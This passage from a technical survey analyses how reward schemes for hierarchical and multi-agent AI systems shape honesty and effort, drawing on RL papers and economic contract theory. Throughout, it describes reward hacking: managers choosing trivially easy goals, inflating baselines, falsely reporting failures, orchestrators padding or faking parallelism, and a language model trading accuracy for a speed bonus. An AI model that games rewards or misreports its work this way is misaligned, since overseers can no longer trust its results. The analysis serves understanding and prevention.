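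If the worker's response is the only thing that gives a message its meaning, "12.5" has plausibly come to mean 10, as in a private code. This is less plausible under a fixed mapping, which rewards the worker most for covering all 12.5 metres and treats 10 as a shortfall. If the worker improves enough to cover the full distance, it will overshoot by 2.5 metres until the manager learns to adjust. Before the worker improves, anyone who reads the messages would conclude that the task needs 12.5 metres and that the worker keeps failing.

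Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018) explicitly accept this view of goals in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a goal as "an identifier to a low-level behavior" that the manager is trying to bring about, rather than as a state for the worker to reach. On that view, "12.5" is just the label of the behaviour that covers 10 metres. This is a sensible way to analyse performance, but it doesn't address whether the label is honest.

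A better worker would remove the manager's reason to exaggerate. Decoy goals are harder to eliminate, because even a perfectly competent worker opens the door on its way to the red landmark. If the vocabulary includes an order to open the door, that order and the decoy can earn the same reward, so rewarding the final outcome gives the manager no reason to prefer the honest order. If there is no such order, the decoy may be the only way to get the door open.

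### Results the manager cannot name

Ahilan and Dayan make their main claim on the condition that the manager has "an adequate set of subgoals" to choose from. In the simplest failure, the manager has no message for A, so it has to order B and gets an expected reward of only 1.8, however honest it is.

Nachum and colleagues measure what a poor vocabulary costs. They compare the best possible policy with the best policy available to a manager that can act only by sending goals:

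loss = max over states s of [ V_best(s) − V_goals(s) ]

Their simplest theorem covers a manager that sends a new goal at every step. Suppose that for each action in each state, some goal leads the worker to produce nearly the same next state. "Nearly" means that the chance of any outcome differs by at most ε. Then

loss ≤ ε · 2γ·R_max / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, in any state. The vocabulary doesn't need a goal for every action, since two actions with the same effect can share one. A second theorem extends the result to goals that last for several steps, and requires the vocabulary to reproduce the effects of whole stretches of behaviour.

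The bound is useful only when ε is small. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, it multiplies ε by 180, so an error of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 1.8. An error of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 18, which is barely informative because no two returns can differ by more than 20 in this case. The theorem also doesn't depend on what the goals mean, so an adequate vocabulary makes good results possible even if its messages don't mean what they appear to mean. If a designer swapped the labels of any two goals, the manager could still produce all the same behaviours, and the loss would be unchanged.

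Nachum and colleagues also turned the bound into a training objective for a goal vocabulary. They tested it on simulated robots that had to get through a U-shaped corridor or push blocks. As a benchmark, they used the robot's map coordinates, which they knew to be a suitable vocabulary. Outside the simplest tasks, theirs was the only learned vocabulary that came close to this benchmark. Goals learned end to end from the task's reward did poorly, which Nachum and colleagues attributed to subtasks that those goals can't represent. When the task was to move a block, the learned vocabulary mostly tracked the block's position and gave less weight to the robot's own, which is reasonable because the reward depends on the block.

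Later work has varied how the vocabulary is learned. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single fixed mapping from states to goals with a probability distribution over possible mappings. It reports better results than earlier methods, including in environments with random elements.

A vocabulary can also preserve the wrong information. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a worker that can step left or right along a line of whole numbers. The goal's value depends only on its distance from the worker, so a code that gives only the distance is enough to calculate the value exactly. But a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right both become "1", so the worker can't tell which way to go even though every message is true.

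They call a code action-sufficient if, once the worker knows its own state and the message, learning the full goal would reveal nothing more about the best action:

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

Here A is the best action, G the full goal, S the state and Z the message. In the example, if left and right are equally likely, the quantity is one bit, and the worker can do no better than guess, however much it trains.

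This matters in practice because popular methods learn their goal codes by predicting value. Hyeon and colleagues tested such a code on simulated tasks that involve moving cubes. The worker using it did much worse than one whose code was trained jointly with its choice of actions. A planner gave both workers correct subgoals, so bad goals can't explain the difference. In the full hierarchy, where the manager chose the subgoals, the jointly trained code raised the success rate with four cubes from 1% to 28% on one of the two datasets and from 2% to 8% on the other.

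Giving the worker the whole goal would satisfy the condition automatically. But in one of the three-cube tests, this succeeded only 23% of the time, against 41% for the code trained with the worker. Hyeon and colleagues attribute the gap to irrelevant detail, which makes a full description of the goal hard for the manager to predict. So a vocabulary has to give the worker enough detail to act on while staying simple enough for the manager to use.

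## Paying the manager on the worker's progress

Suppose attainment pay gives the manager 1 each time the worker reaches the goal the manager set. In the example of goals A and B, the manager then earns 0.3 on average for setting A and 0.9 for setting B. It therefore sets B, although A yields more true reward on average (3, against 1.8).

An easier goal would earn the manager an even higher reward. When the manager is rewarded for the worker attaining its goal, the best order is one the worker can't fail, such as "stay where you are". For example, a worker that covers only 80% of whatever distance the manager names hits its target exactly only when that distance is zero metres.

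Such orders are sincere but inaccurate. Rewarding the manager only for goals the worker attains does remove the motive for decoys, because a manager that gets no reward for an open door has no reason to send a worker across the pressure plate.

### Mixing attainment with outcome

Designers can combine the two kinds of pay. Let w be the weight on attainment and 1 − w the weight on the true reward. The manager's expected pay is then

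Goal A: 0.3w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 2.7w

Goal B: 0.9w + 1.8(1 − w) = 1.8 − 0.9w

The two are equal at w = 2/3. Below that the manager orders A, and above it the manager orders B.

This threshold depends on the units of the true reward. If the designer scored the same task with A worth 1 and B worth 0.2, the choice would flip at w = 1/6. With values of 100 and 20, it would flip at about 0.95. A weight therefore means little until we know the scale of both rewards.

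Attainment pay is clearer when expressed as a bonus in units of true reward. A leads B by 1.2 in expected true reward, and B leads A by 0.6 in the chance of success, so the manager orders B once the bonus for a success exceeds 1.2 / 0.6 = 2. This threshold changes as the worker learns. If the worker learned to reach A 60% of the time, the manager would keep ordering A for any bonus below 14. The same bonus can therefore do harm early in training and become harmless later, but it becomes harmless only if the worker gets enough practice at A in the meantime.

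### Paying for improvement

Rewarding the manager for the worker's learning progress can favour a goal that does nothing for the task. Suppose practice on such a goal, C, raises the worker's success rate from 0.1 to 0.5, giving the manager a reward of 0.4. Practice on B can never give the manager more than 0.1, because the worker already succeeds at B 90% of the time. If the same amount of practice on A would raise the success rate from 0.3 to 0.5, the manager would get only 0.2, so it has the worker practise C.

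This error is partly self-limiting. Over training, the manager's rewards for a goal add up to the final success rate minus the starting one. Once the worker stops improving at C, the manager earns no more reward for setting it and moves on, whereas a manager rewarded for attainment could keep earning reward from an easy goal forever. The limit holds only if the designer deducts reward when a success rate falls. Otherwise the manager can let a skill lapse and be rewarded again for restoring it.

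The manager can easily manipulate the starting rate. If the designer relies on the manager to report it, a manager that reports 0 instead of 0.1 for goal C earns 0.5 instead of 0.4. The manager can also lower the rate without lying. Suppose it gives vague orders while the designer measures the starting rate for B, and the worker succeeds only 40% of the time. Clear orders then bring the success rate back to 90%, and the manager earns 0.5 although the worker has learned nothing. An independent evaluator that used the same fixed instructions to measure the starting and final rates would prevent both tricks.

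Measurement error is a problem even with an honest manager. With 20 attempts before and 20 after, and a success rate near one half, the standard error of the measured change is about 0.16. A true gain of 0.05 would be too small to detect, and a manager that pursued the largest measured gain would often be responding to chance.

### Why designers use such pay anyway

Success is often too rare for the manager to learn from. If a job requires five goals in a row and the worker reaches each one 30% of the time, the whole job succeeds about once in 400 attempts. A manager rewarded only for finished jobs almost always gets zero, while one rewarded for each goal the worker reaches gets feedback after every goal.

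A reward of zero also doesn't show whether the manager set a bad goal or the worker failed at a good one. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is especially a problem early in training, when the worker can't yet carry out any of its goals.

Goals out of reach teach the worker nothing either. The arithmetic is easy to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method for language models in which the model makes several attempts at one problem. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThreadWeaver*, give the advantage of attempt i as

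Adv_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. The model learns only from problems it sometimes solves.

### Teachers and students

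This is the case for teacher-student schemes, in which a teacher sets goals mainly so that a student will learn from them. The teacher may be a language model that writes problems for another language model. Its pay can be the student's learning progress, or it can depend on how close the problem is to intermediate difficulty, for example

pay = p(1 − p)

where p is the student's success rate. This is the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, so it is largest when the student succeeds half the time. At their starting rates, A pays 0.21 while B and C pay 0.09 each, so the teacher picks A.

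The two rules fail in different ways. If the problem is to guess which way a coin will land, the student succeeds half the time and never improves. The learning-progress reward therefore soon drops to zero, but the intermediate-difficulty rule keeps giving its maximum reward of 0.25. A language model could get the same effect with an ambiguous question, or with a wrong answer key that the student happens to match half the time. Neither rule measures whether the problem is relevant to what the designer wants the student to learn.

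A practice goal needn't be worth anything in itself. If practising C also makes the worker better at A, C may be the right exercise. A designer can allow for this by rewarding the manager for the worker's improvement on the real task, whatever the worker practised. If work on C raises the success rate at A from 0.3 to 0.4, each later attempt at A is worth 1 more on average, and the manager is rewarded for that gain. If the success rate at A doesn't change, the manager gets no reward for setting C. This method still rewards outcomes, but over a longer period, and it brings back the problem of rare outcomes because the improvement may take a long time to show.

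### Penalties for goals out of reach

Levy, Platt and Saenko took another approach in *Hierarchical Actor-Critic* (2017), which penalises the manager for goals that the worker misses under test. According to Kreidieh and colleagues, the method trains the manager on experience revised in hindsight, as though an optimal worker had produced it. This involves relabelling, which replaces the goal the manager set with one the worker reached. Relabelled experience contains only successes, so the manager needs the tests to learn which goals are beyond the worker's reach.

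A penalty for each missed goal changes the manager's choice in the same way as a bonus for each goal reached. If the penalty is c, A is worth 3 − 0.7c and B is worth 1.8 − 0.1c, so the manager switches to B once c exceeds 2. If the designer tests only one goal in four, c must exceed 8. The two schemes differ when the manager decides how many goals to set, because a bonus for every success rewards it for setting many trivial goals and a penalty for every miss does not.

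### Giving the manager a share of the worker's reward

Kreidieh and colleagues add the worker's return to the manager's:

J′ = J_manager + λ · J_worker

J_manager is the return from the task, and J_worker is the worker's reward for following goals. With λ = 0, the manager is rewarded only for the task's outcome, as usual.

The manager also learns how a small change in its goal would change the worker's reward, because training passes gradients back from the worker. Vezhnevets and colleagues rejected this kind of training for FeUdal Networks, but in Kreidieh and colleagues' system, the designer still chooses the reward function that defines what following a goal means. The manager can raise the worker's reward in two ways: by choosing goals the worker is able to pursue or, if the reward increases as the worker gets closer to the goal, by moving the goal towards where the worker was already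 going.

Small weights worked well in the tests. In one, a simulated four-legged robot collected apples and avoided bombs, gaining or losing a point for each. With λ = 0.01, the best return averaged 4.10 over ten runs, compared with 3.04 for the same hierarchy with λ = 0. On a simulated highway, where some automated cars tried to smooth out traffic jams, the figures were 4,546 with λ = 0.01 and 3,852 with λ = 0. In an easy maze task that required the robot only to walk forward, the extra term made little difference.

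Larger weights slowed training or stopped it altogether. We would expect this if the manager began to favour easy goals, but Kreidieh and colleagues attribute it to an overly strong signal from the worker and don't report whether the goals became easier. Their largest weights also didn't raise the worker's own reward much above its level at the best setting, which is some evidence against the easy-goals explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a manager exploited the weighting.

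Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals*, propose a similar mixture for a manager that reads text. In their main game, a manual explains which weapons work against which monsters. The manager must name the right weapon and then the right monster, and the worker must reach them. The proposed loss rewards the manager if the worker reaches the named target, and also if the player wins.

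Their experiments don't test this mixture. They trained the manager separately to imitate target sequences from random games that succeeded. Its goals were nearly perfect, since the full system won 95.7% of games on the larger board and the same worker with the correct targets won about 96%. With random targets, the worker won only about 12%, so a competent worker is little use without the right goals. Rewarding the manager when the worker reaches its target would not have helped much with choosing those goals, since the wrong weapon may be just as easy to reach as the right one.

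One of their comparisons bears on what should count as reaching a goal. When they rewarded the worker for touching the target even if a monster then killed it, the worker learned to take reckless routes, and the win rate on the larger board fell to about 76%. The narrow test of success distorted the worker's behaviour, and a manager rewarded by the same test would have had no incentive to correct it.

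### Kimi K2.5's orchestrator reward

Language-model orchestrators raise the same problem on a larger scale. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), defines its orchestrator's reward as

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. Moonshot added it to counter what it calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself and never learns whether delegation would help. The middle term is the rate at which sub-agents finish their assigned subtasks, so it is a form of attainment pay. The last term, r_perf, is outcome pay because it scores the success and quality of the solution.

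The middle term is there because the first gives the orchestrator a bonus for creating sub-agents, and it can create many of them without dividing the work usefully. *Kimi K2.5* calls this spurious parallelism and classes it as reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the designer wanted. The passage that introduces the finish term explains the danger but gives no example from training and no measure of how often it occurred, so it is best read as a failure the designers anticipated.

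The finish term discourages the orchestrator from creating sub-agents that get nowhere, but not from assigning trivial work. Suppose one way of dividing a job gives sub-agents hard, useful pieces, of which they finish 70%, and leads to a correct answer 80% of the time. Another gives them trivial pieces, which they always finish, and leads to a correct answer half the time. If both create the same number of sub-agents, the comparison is between 0.8 + 0.7λ₂ and 0.5 + λ₂, so the trivial division earns more reward whenever λ₂ is above 1.

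Moonshot reduces both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over training. By the end, only the outcome is rewarded, and the useful division earns more, 0.8 to 0.5. The bonus for creating sub-agents is also gone, so spurious parallelism no longer brings any gain. The remaining risk is that the orchestrator has settled into trivial delegation by then and no longer tries alternatives that earn more.

The sub-agents don't learn during this training. Moonshot froze them to separate the quality of the coordination from the quality of the work, since a correct final answer doesn't prove that every sub-agent did its job. Because the sub-agents are frozen, the orchestrator can raise the finish rate only by changing what it asks for or how it asks. Clearer instructions and easier subtasks would both raise the rate, so the rate alone doesn't show which one caused the increase.

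A limit on time provides another check. The system counts an episode's length in critical steps:

critical steps = Σ over stages t of [ S_main(t) + max over i of S_sub,i(t) ]

S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by sub-agent i. Only the slowest sub-agent in each stage counts toward the total. If the orchestrator takes one step and gives a 30-step job to one sub-agent, the stage counts as 31 steps. If it divides the job evenly among three, the stage counts as 11. Adding five more sub-agents with two steps of busywork each would leave the total at 11, so this measure neither rewards nor penalizes padding.

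Moonshot reports that accuracy and parallelism both rose during training. On broad search tasks, the resulting system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its F1 score (which penalises both missing and wrong items) rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. These results suggest that much of the delegation was useful, but they compare many agents with one, so they don't isolate the effect of the finish term. Zhang cautions that the published figures for the scale of Kimi's agent swarms come from company reports that nobody has independently reproduced.

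### Rewards for valid plans

A designer can also reward something weaker than completion. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained an orchestrator that proposes a milestone, plans the subtasks to reach it, and assigns them to other agents. Each decision gets a completeness reward of 1 if it is well formed and executable, and 0 otherwise. To earn the 1, a plan must contain all the required fields, name agents that exist, avoid circular dependencies, and produce some result when it runs.

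With the reward, 95.4% of plans were executable, compared with 60.4% without it. The main problem was circular or otherwise invalid dependencies. The reward matters for learning because a plan that can't run gives no evidence of whether its milestone was a good idea. But the reward doesn't measure whether the milestone was worth reaching, so a pointless milestone with an executable plan would earn it in full. Its weight is 0.1, compared with 1 for task performance.

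To judge the value of a milestone, Liu and colleagues return to the same point in a job, try alternative milestones or plans, and compare how often each leads to a correct final answer. This gives the orchestrator more informative feedback without rewarding it for setting easy goals. When they replaced this branching with independent attempts, average performance fell from 52.3 to 48.8 on mathematics and from 14.2 to 10.0 on research tasks. However, exploring the branches requires extra computation.

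Their third reward, for low cost, also has a weight of 0.1, but low-cost decisions earn it whether or not the answer is correct. If every alternative fails, they all get the same performance reward, so among equally valid plans the cost reward favours the one with the lowest cost. This follows from the formulas, but Liu and colleagues don't report it as a problem, and overall their orchestrator outperformed every system they compared it with.

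### A measured case of gaming

The clearest measurements come from Lian and colleagues' ThreadWeaver, a language model that splits its own reasoning on mathematics problems. It writes a list of subtasks, and copies of it work on them in parallel without seeing one another's work. The subtasks are goal messages, although the manager and workers are the same model.

The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus a bonus for parallel work:

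bonus = min(0.5η, 0.2), where η = 1 − L_longest / L_total

L_total is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model writes, and L_longest is the number in the longest chain that must be written in sequence. A wrong answer earns no bonus. Lian and colleagues chose values that kept the bonus small so that the model would not sacrifice accuracy for speed.

The cap limits the incentive to trade accuracy for the bonus but doesn't remove it. A correct answer earns at most 1.2 instead of 1, so a model that went from no bonus to the full bonus would get a higher average reward even if its success rate fell from 90% to just above 75%. The formula also rewards padding, because extra text in a short thread raises L_total, and with it the bonus, without changing L_longest or how long the user waits.

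Something close to this happened in a version of the training that used the usual GRPO formula, where the model learned to favour parallelism over correctness. Lian and colleagues trace this to the division by σ. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct, and half earn a bonus of 0.10 while the others earn 0.12. The rewards differ from their mean by only 0.01, but σ is also 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. These are as large as the advantages in a group where half the answers are right and half are wrong (ignoring bonuses). The division thus stops the small weight given to speed from limiting its influence. Lian and colleagues therefore subtracted the mean but did not divide by σ.

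They compared the two versions on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The last two columns apply their formula to the average token counts.

| Training | Accuracy | Total tokens | Longest chain | η | Bonus if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With division by σ | 74.8% | 30,100 | 18,700 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Without it | 79.9% | 21,100 | 16,900 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The first model earned nearly twice the bonus, but its longest chain was longer and its answers were worse. It had produced more parallel text without saving time. Both versions capped the bonus and limited it to correct answers, so those safeguards were not enough by themselves.

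The corrected version shows little sign of gaming. Over six sets of problems, it averaged 71.9% accuracy, against 72.2% for a comparable model that reasoned sequentially, and its longest chain was shorter on every set. It wrote at most 11% more text in total than the sequential model, so it was not padding on a large scale. Speed gains also looked much the same when Lian and colleagues included wrong answers, so its speed did not come mainly from giving up early. In a test on real hardware, spreading the threads over four processors cut the average time per problem from 162 to 142 seconds.

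Some useless delegation remained. Lian and colleagues give a single example, a problem about the number of zeros at the end of 42 factorial. Two supposedly separate threads largely repeated the same calculation and ignored the division of labour in the subtask list. Because the final answer was correct, the reward formula counted the duplicated work as parallel and added a bonus for it. They don't say how common such cases were.

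## Payment rules that reward truthful targets

Under the payment rules so far, the designer rewards the manager only for outcomes, not for reporting what it expects. But a manager often knows more than the designer about what its workers can do. Economists have long studied how to pay people to reveal such knowledge truthfully.

### Incentive compatibility and the revelation principle

Outcome pay is incentive-compatible under the premises given earlier, but a dishonest message can earn as much as an honest one. A rule is strictly incentive-compatible if every lie earns less than the truth. Under the most robust rules, telling the truth is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other agents do. Under weaker rules, it is best only if the others also play their equilibrium strategies.

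Suppose a rule works well, but only because the manager lies in a predictable way. According to the revelation principle, another rule gives the same result with an honest manager. Under this new rule, the manager reports what it knows, and a program turns the report into the lie the manager would have told, then applies the original rule to that lie. Telling the truth now earns the manager what its best lie used to earn, and no other report earns more.

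If a worker covers only 80% of any distance it is given, its manager has to send "12.5" to get 10 metres. If a program multiplies every message by 1.25 before passing it on, the manager does best to send "10", because "12.5" would now make the worker go 12.5 metres.

The principle simplifies the search for a good rule, because a designer can consider only rules under which honesty is optimal. It is less helpful for constructing one, because the designer has to know how the manager would have lied and must commit to using the honest statement only as the rule prescribes. In this example, the worker also still receives an exaggerated order, now from the program.

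### Weitzman's rule

Under the older Soviet system, an enterprise earned a bonus for meeting a target set by planners. As Weitzman explains in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), this gave the enterprise a reason to convince the planners that it could produce little, because a low target is easier to meet. A 1971 reform let each enterprise choose its own target and made the bonus depend on that choice.

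The planners first announce a provisional target, a provisional bonus and three rates. The enterprise then states its own target t, and its planned bonus rises by b for each unit above the provisional target. After it produces an amount y, it receives a for each unit above its stated target or loses c for each unit below it. Leaving out the fixed part of the bonus, the rule is

pay = b·t + a·(y − t) if y ≥ t

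pay = b·t − c·(t − y) if y < t

where 0 < a < b < c. Let a = 0.2, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, and suppose the enterprise is certain to produce 10 units. Stating 10 earns it 5. Stating 8 earns 4 + 0.4 = 4.4, and stating 12 earns 6 − 1.6 = 4.4.

We can also write the same rule as

pay = b·y − (b − a)·(y − t) if y ≥ t

pay = b·y − (c − b)·(t − y) if y < t

With these rates, the enterprise earns 0.5 for every unit it produces and loses 0.3 for every unit by which its target was too high or too low. So if output is certain, a truthful target pays strictly more than any other.

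If output is uncertain, raising the target by one small unit gains b − a when output exceeds the target and loses c − b when it falls short. Let p be the chance of a shortfall. At the best target the two effects balance:

(1 − p)(b − a) = p(c − b), so p = (b − a)/(c − a)

Here p is one half, so the enterprise states its median output. If output is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 15, it states 10. If the planners raised c to 1.7, p would fall to 0.2 and the enterprise would state 7. The lower target would still be truthful, because the planners chose the rates and know that output should fall below the stated target one time in five.

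Weitzman also considers enterprises that can work harder to make up a shortfall. Suppose the extra effort costs 0.6 per unit, less than the penalty of 0.8. The enterprise then makes up any shortfall and chooses its target as though the penalty were 0.6. The formula gives p = 0.75, so the enterprise promises an amount that its usual effort would miss three times in four, and works harder when needed to reach it.

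Paying for output alone would avoid the need for targets. Weitzman keeps them to coordinate production, because other enterprises depend on the promised goods. A shortage can be a disaster for them, and an unexpected surplus may be almost worthless. He therefore recommends setting b to the value of a unit promised in advance, a to the value of an unexpected unit, and c to the cost of an unexpected shortfall. The target that pays the enterprise most is then also the best one for the planners. His case for the scheme is theoretical, and he withheld final judgment pending evidence of how it worked in practice.

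To use the rule in a hierarchy of agents, the designer would take the planners' place and the manager would forecast to the designer how much its workers will deliver. This forecast need not match the orders the manager gives. A manager could tell the designer "7" and tell its workers "12". The rule makes the forecast informative, but the orders depend on the manager's reward for output, as they do under outcome pay.

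### The ratchet effect

Weitzman's rule can fail if current results raise future targets. Bain, Miller and colleagues call this use of past performance the ratchet in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*. They examine the conventional view that it leads enterprises to produce less than they could.

Suppose the planners set next year's provisional target equal to this year's output and leave the provisional bonus unchanged. One more unit this year, promised in advance, earns 0.5 now but lowers next year's bonus by 0.5. If the enterprise discounts next year by a tenth, it gains only 0.05 overall, so it will hold back if it values the extra effort at more than that. If provisional targets never come down again, the extra unit reduces the bonus in every later year, for a total discounted loss of up to 4.5.

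The enterprise can still state its target truthfully under these conditions. It plans to produce little, says so, and then produces that amount. The rule still rewards accurate targets, but it no longer reveals how much the enterprise could have produced.

The Soviet reform fixed the rates and provisional targets for five years at a time, which Weitzman thought would reduce the problem without removing it. But the instructions allowed planners to reassign targets in extraordinary situations, so an enterprise couldn't be sure they would keep to the plan.

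A learning agent has a reason to hold back only if the higher target that follows good performance affects rewards included in its training objective. If each episode is separate and the designer raises the target between episodes, a manager trained on the return of one episode loses nothing by doing well. An agent that works for the same user over a long period is more likely to have a reason to hold back. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that earlier contract models for AI cover a single exchange or service, and proposes contracts for relationships that last for weeks, in which the agent's memory and reputation carry over.

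### Honest forecasts and the choice of goal

A designer can also ask the manager for the probability that a worker will reach its goal and grade the answer with a scoring rule. A common choice is the quadratic or Brier score, written here so that higher is better:

score = 1 − (p − z)²

The manager's forecast is p, and z is 1 if the worker reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of success is q, the expected score is

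1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p = q. Forecasting 0.5 when the true chance is 0.3 lowers the expected score by 0.04. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if only the honest forecast gets the highest expected score.

However, the middle term depends on which goal the manager chose. With success rates of 30% for goal A and 90% for goal B, an honest forecaster expects these scores:

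Goal A: 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79

Goal B: 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91

A manager paid only the score would order B and forecast it truthfully. A goal that the worker always reaches would score 1, and so would an impossible goal. This is the opposite of the intermediate-difficulty rule for teachers, which pays q(1 − q). A manager paid both amounts at equal weight would be indifferent between all goals.

The designer can add the score, weighted by w, to outcome pay. The manager then expects 3 + 0.79w from A and 1.8 + 0.91w from B, and earns more from A as long as w is below 10. When w is above 20, the manager earns the most by sending an order that no worker could carry out and forecasting certain failure.

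Any weight above zero makes the honest forecast strictly best, so in theory the designer never needs a large one, but learning from a small weight may be slow. With w = 1, for example, the false forecast of 0.5 lowers the manager's pay by only 0.04 on average, while the outcome pay for A jumps between 0 and 10. A designer could avoid the conflict by training a separate forecaster on the score and paying the manager only for outcomes, or by scoring the manager only on goals that someone else chose.

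Weitzman's rule also favours predictable results. Suppose one plan always yields 10 units, and another yields 5 or 17 with equal chance, for an average of 11. With the original rates, the first plan pays 5. The second pays 5.5 for its average output but loses 1.8 for its average miss of 6 units, which leaves 3.7. The enterprise therefore chooses the first plan, which is right if surprises really do cost the planners 0.3 per unit but wrong if the planners care only about total output.

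### Who bears the cost of the reward

Weitzman's planners can see how much the enterprise produced. The incentives change if only the party that pays can judge the work. *Personality and conflict in principal-agent* notes that when pay depends on an employer's own impressions, the employer gains by claiming that performance was poor.

A manager has the same incentive if it pays its worker out of its own return. If it owes the worker 8 for reaching goal A and nobody else can check the result, it can keep the 8 by reporting a failure. The worker soon learns that reaching A earns it nothing.

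MacLeod (2003), in *Optimal contracting with subjective evaluation*, found that the best contract in such cases makes pay vary less than it would if others could verify performance. He also established a more basic limit, which Lang (2023) quotes: no contract that balances the budget can draw out subjective information. When the budget balances, whatever the employer saves comes out of the worker's pay, so the employer always benefits from a bad evaluation.

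A third party can break this link. The manager gives up 8 after every attempt, and the 8 goes to the worker after a success or to an outsider after a failure. The manager then loses the same amount whatever it reports, so it no longer gains by calling a success a failure. With real money, this is wasteful. In one contract from a later paper by MacLeod and Tan, the employer reports first, and the worker's own information is used to punish the employer for lying. That works only if the worker knows something about how well it did.

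Worker rewards that take nothing from the manager's own reward, like those in Ahilan and Dayan's system, remove the manager's reason to understate performance, but they don't give it a reason to be accurate. The manager can also exaggerate on the worker's behalf without losing anything, which makes collusion easier. And these rewards aren't available when a manager has to hire agents that belong to someone else.

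### Contracts for reinforcement learners

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) studies learned payments that come out of the payer's own reward. The principal, in the manager's position, sees the state and offers a non-negative payment for each possible outcome. The agent, in the worker's position, sees the offer and chooses an action that the principal can't observe. The outcome determines the payment and influences the next state.

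In one of their examples, the agent has a costly action and a free one. The costly action costs it 0.8 and produces a good outcome 90% of the time. The free action produces one only 10% of the time. A good outcome is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal. Considering one step alone, a payment x for a good outcome makes the costly action worthwhile if

0.9x − 0.8 ≥ 0.1x, so x ≥ 1

A principal that offers exactly 1 expects 0.9 × (1.56 − 1) = 0.5. If it offers nothing, the agent takes the free action and the principal expects 0.16.

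When a task takes several steps, the best contract also depends on what the agent expects to earn later. Ivanov and colleagues look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the agent's action in every state is its best response to the contracts, and the principal's contract is the best one for the principal from that state onwards. This rules out empty threats. For example, the principal can't credibly threaten to offer nothing after a bad outcome to make the agent try harder at first, because after a bad outcome the principal would do better to offer the usual contract. A principal that could bind itself to its threats might earn more.

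Their algorithm starts with arbitrary contracts, such as no payments at all, and then repeats two steps:

1. It finds the agent's best policy given the current contracts.
2. It finds the principal's best contracts given how the agent responds.

If the solutions are exact and the game lasts at most T steps, this procedure reaches the equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. The first round settles behaviour in the final states, where there is no future to consider. Each later round settles behaviour in earlier states, working back towards the start.

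In the learning version, both sides use Q-learning. The agent estimates what each action is worth apart from the immediate payment, so adding the expected payment shows how it would respond to any offer. The principal learns which action it wants from the agent. A linear program (a standard method of optimisation) then finds the cheapest contract under which that action earns the agent at least as much as any other:

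payment(wanted action) + value(wanted action) ≥ payment(other action) + value(other action)

This is an incentive constraint like the one for truth-telling, but applied to actions. Calculating it requires the agent's value estimates, so training the principal requires access to the agent's internals.

A small error in the payment can greatly reduce the principal's reward. If the principal in the example offers 0.99 instead of 1, the agent switches to the free action and the principal's expected reward falls from 0.5 to 0.06. An offer of 1.01 would have cost the principal only 0.01. Ivanov and colleagues therefore propose nudging, adding small extra payments to keep the agent from switching. With nudging, they can bound how much the principal loses from learning errors. The bound is looser when different actions lead to similar outcomes, because the agent's expected pay then differs less between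 actions.

The first tests used random game trees with two actions at each point. Against an agent that responded perfectly, the learned contracts came within 1–2% of the best possible reward for the principal, even without nudging. The principal chose the best action to encourage in only about 90% of states, so its mistakes were probably in states that rarely came up or mattered little.

The second test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A player gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so the total is higher if each leaves the other's coins alone, but selfish learners take both. The principal aimed to maximise the players' total reward while paying as little as possible. It recommended actions to both players, using contracts designed to make following the recommendation a dominant strategy.

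During training, the players matched the total reward of fully cooperative players, and the principal's payments came to just over 30% of that total. Ivanov and colleagues then trained new players from scratch with the learned contracts. Total reward and payments stayed close to their earlier levels, and the new players followed the recommendations in roughly 80–90% of states. A simpler scheme with the same budget, which paid the players a fixed share of the total reward, did much worse, paying too much in some states and too little in others.

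The new players were ordinary learners, so the test doesn't rule out that a cleverer player could find a profitable deviation. On a smaller grid, the method needed a form of nudging to perform well. The experiments show that the principal can learn to pay for the right actions, but they don't test whether it would tell the truth about something only it could see, because it has no private information about the task in this model.

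### Work that is only partly measured

All these contracts depend on measuring the result. If a designer can measure only part of it, even an accurate measure can do harm. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use the example of a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless.

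The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides it, so without a bonus he follows the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for speed gives him a reason to put all his effort into speed, which makes the job worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

This extreme result depends on the builder being able to swap one kind of effort for the other freely. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If the measure is free of noise and the builder does some of both kinds of work, the best bonus is

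bonus = B₁ − d·B₂

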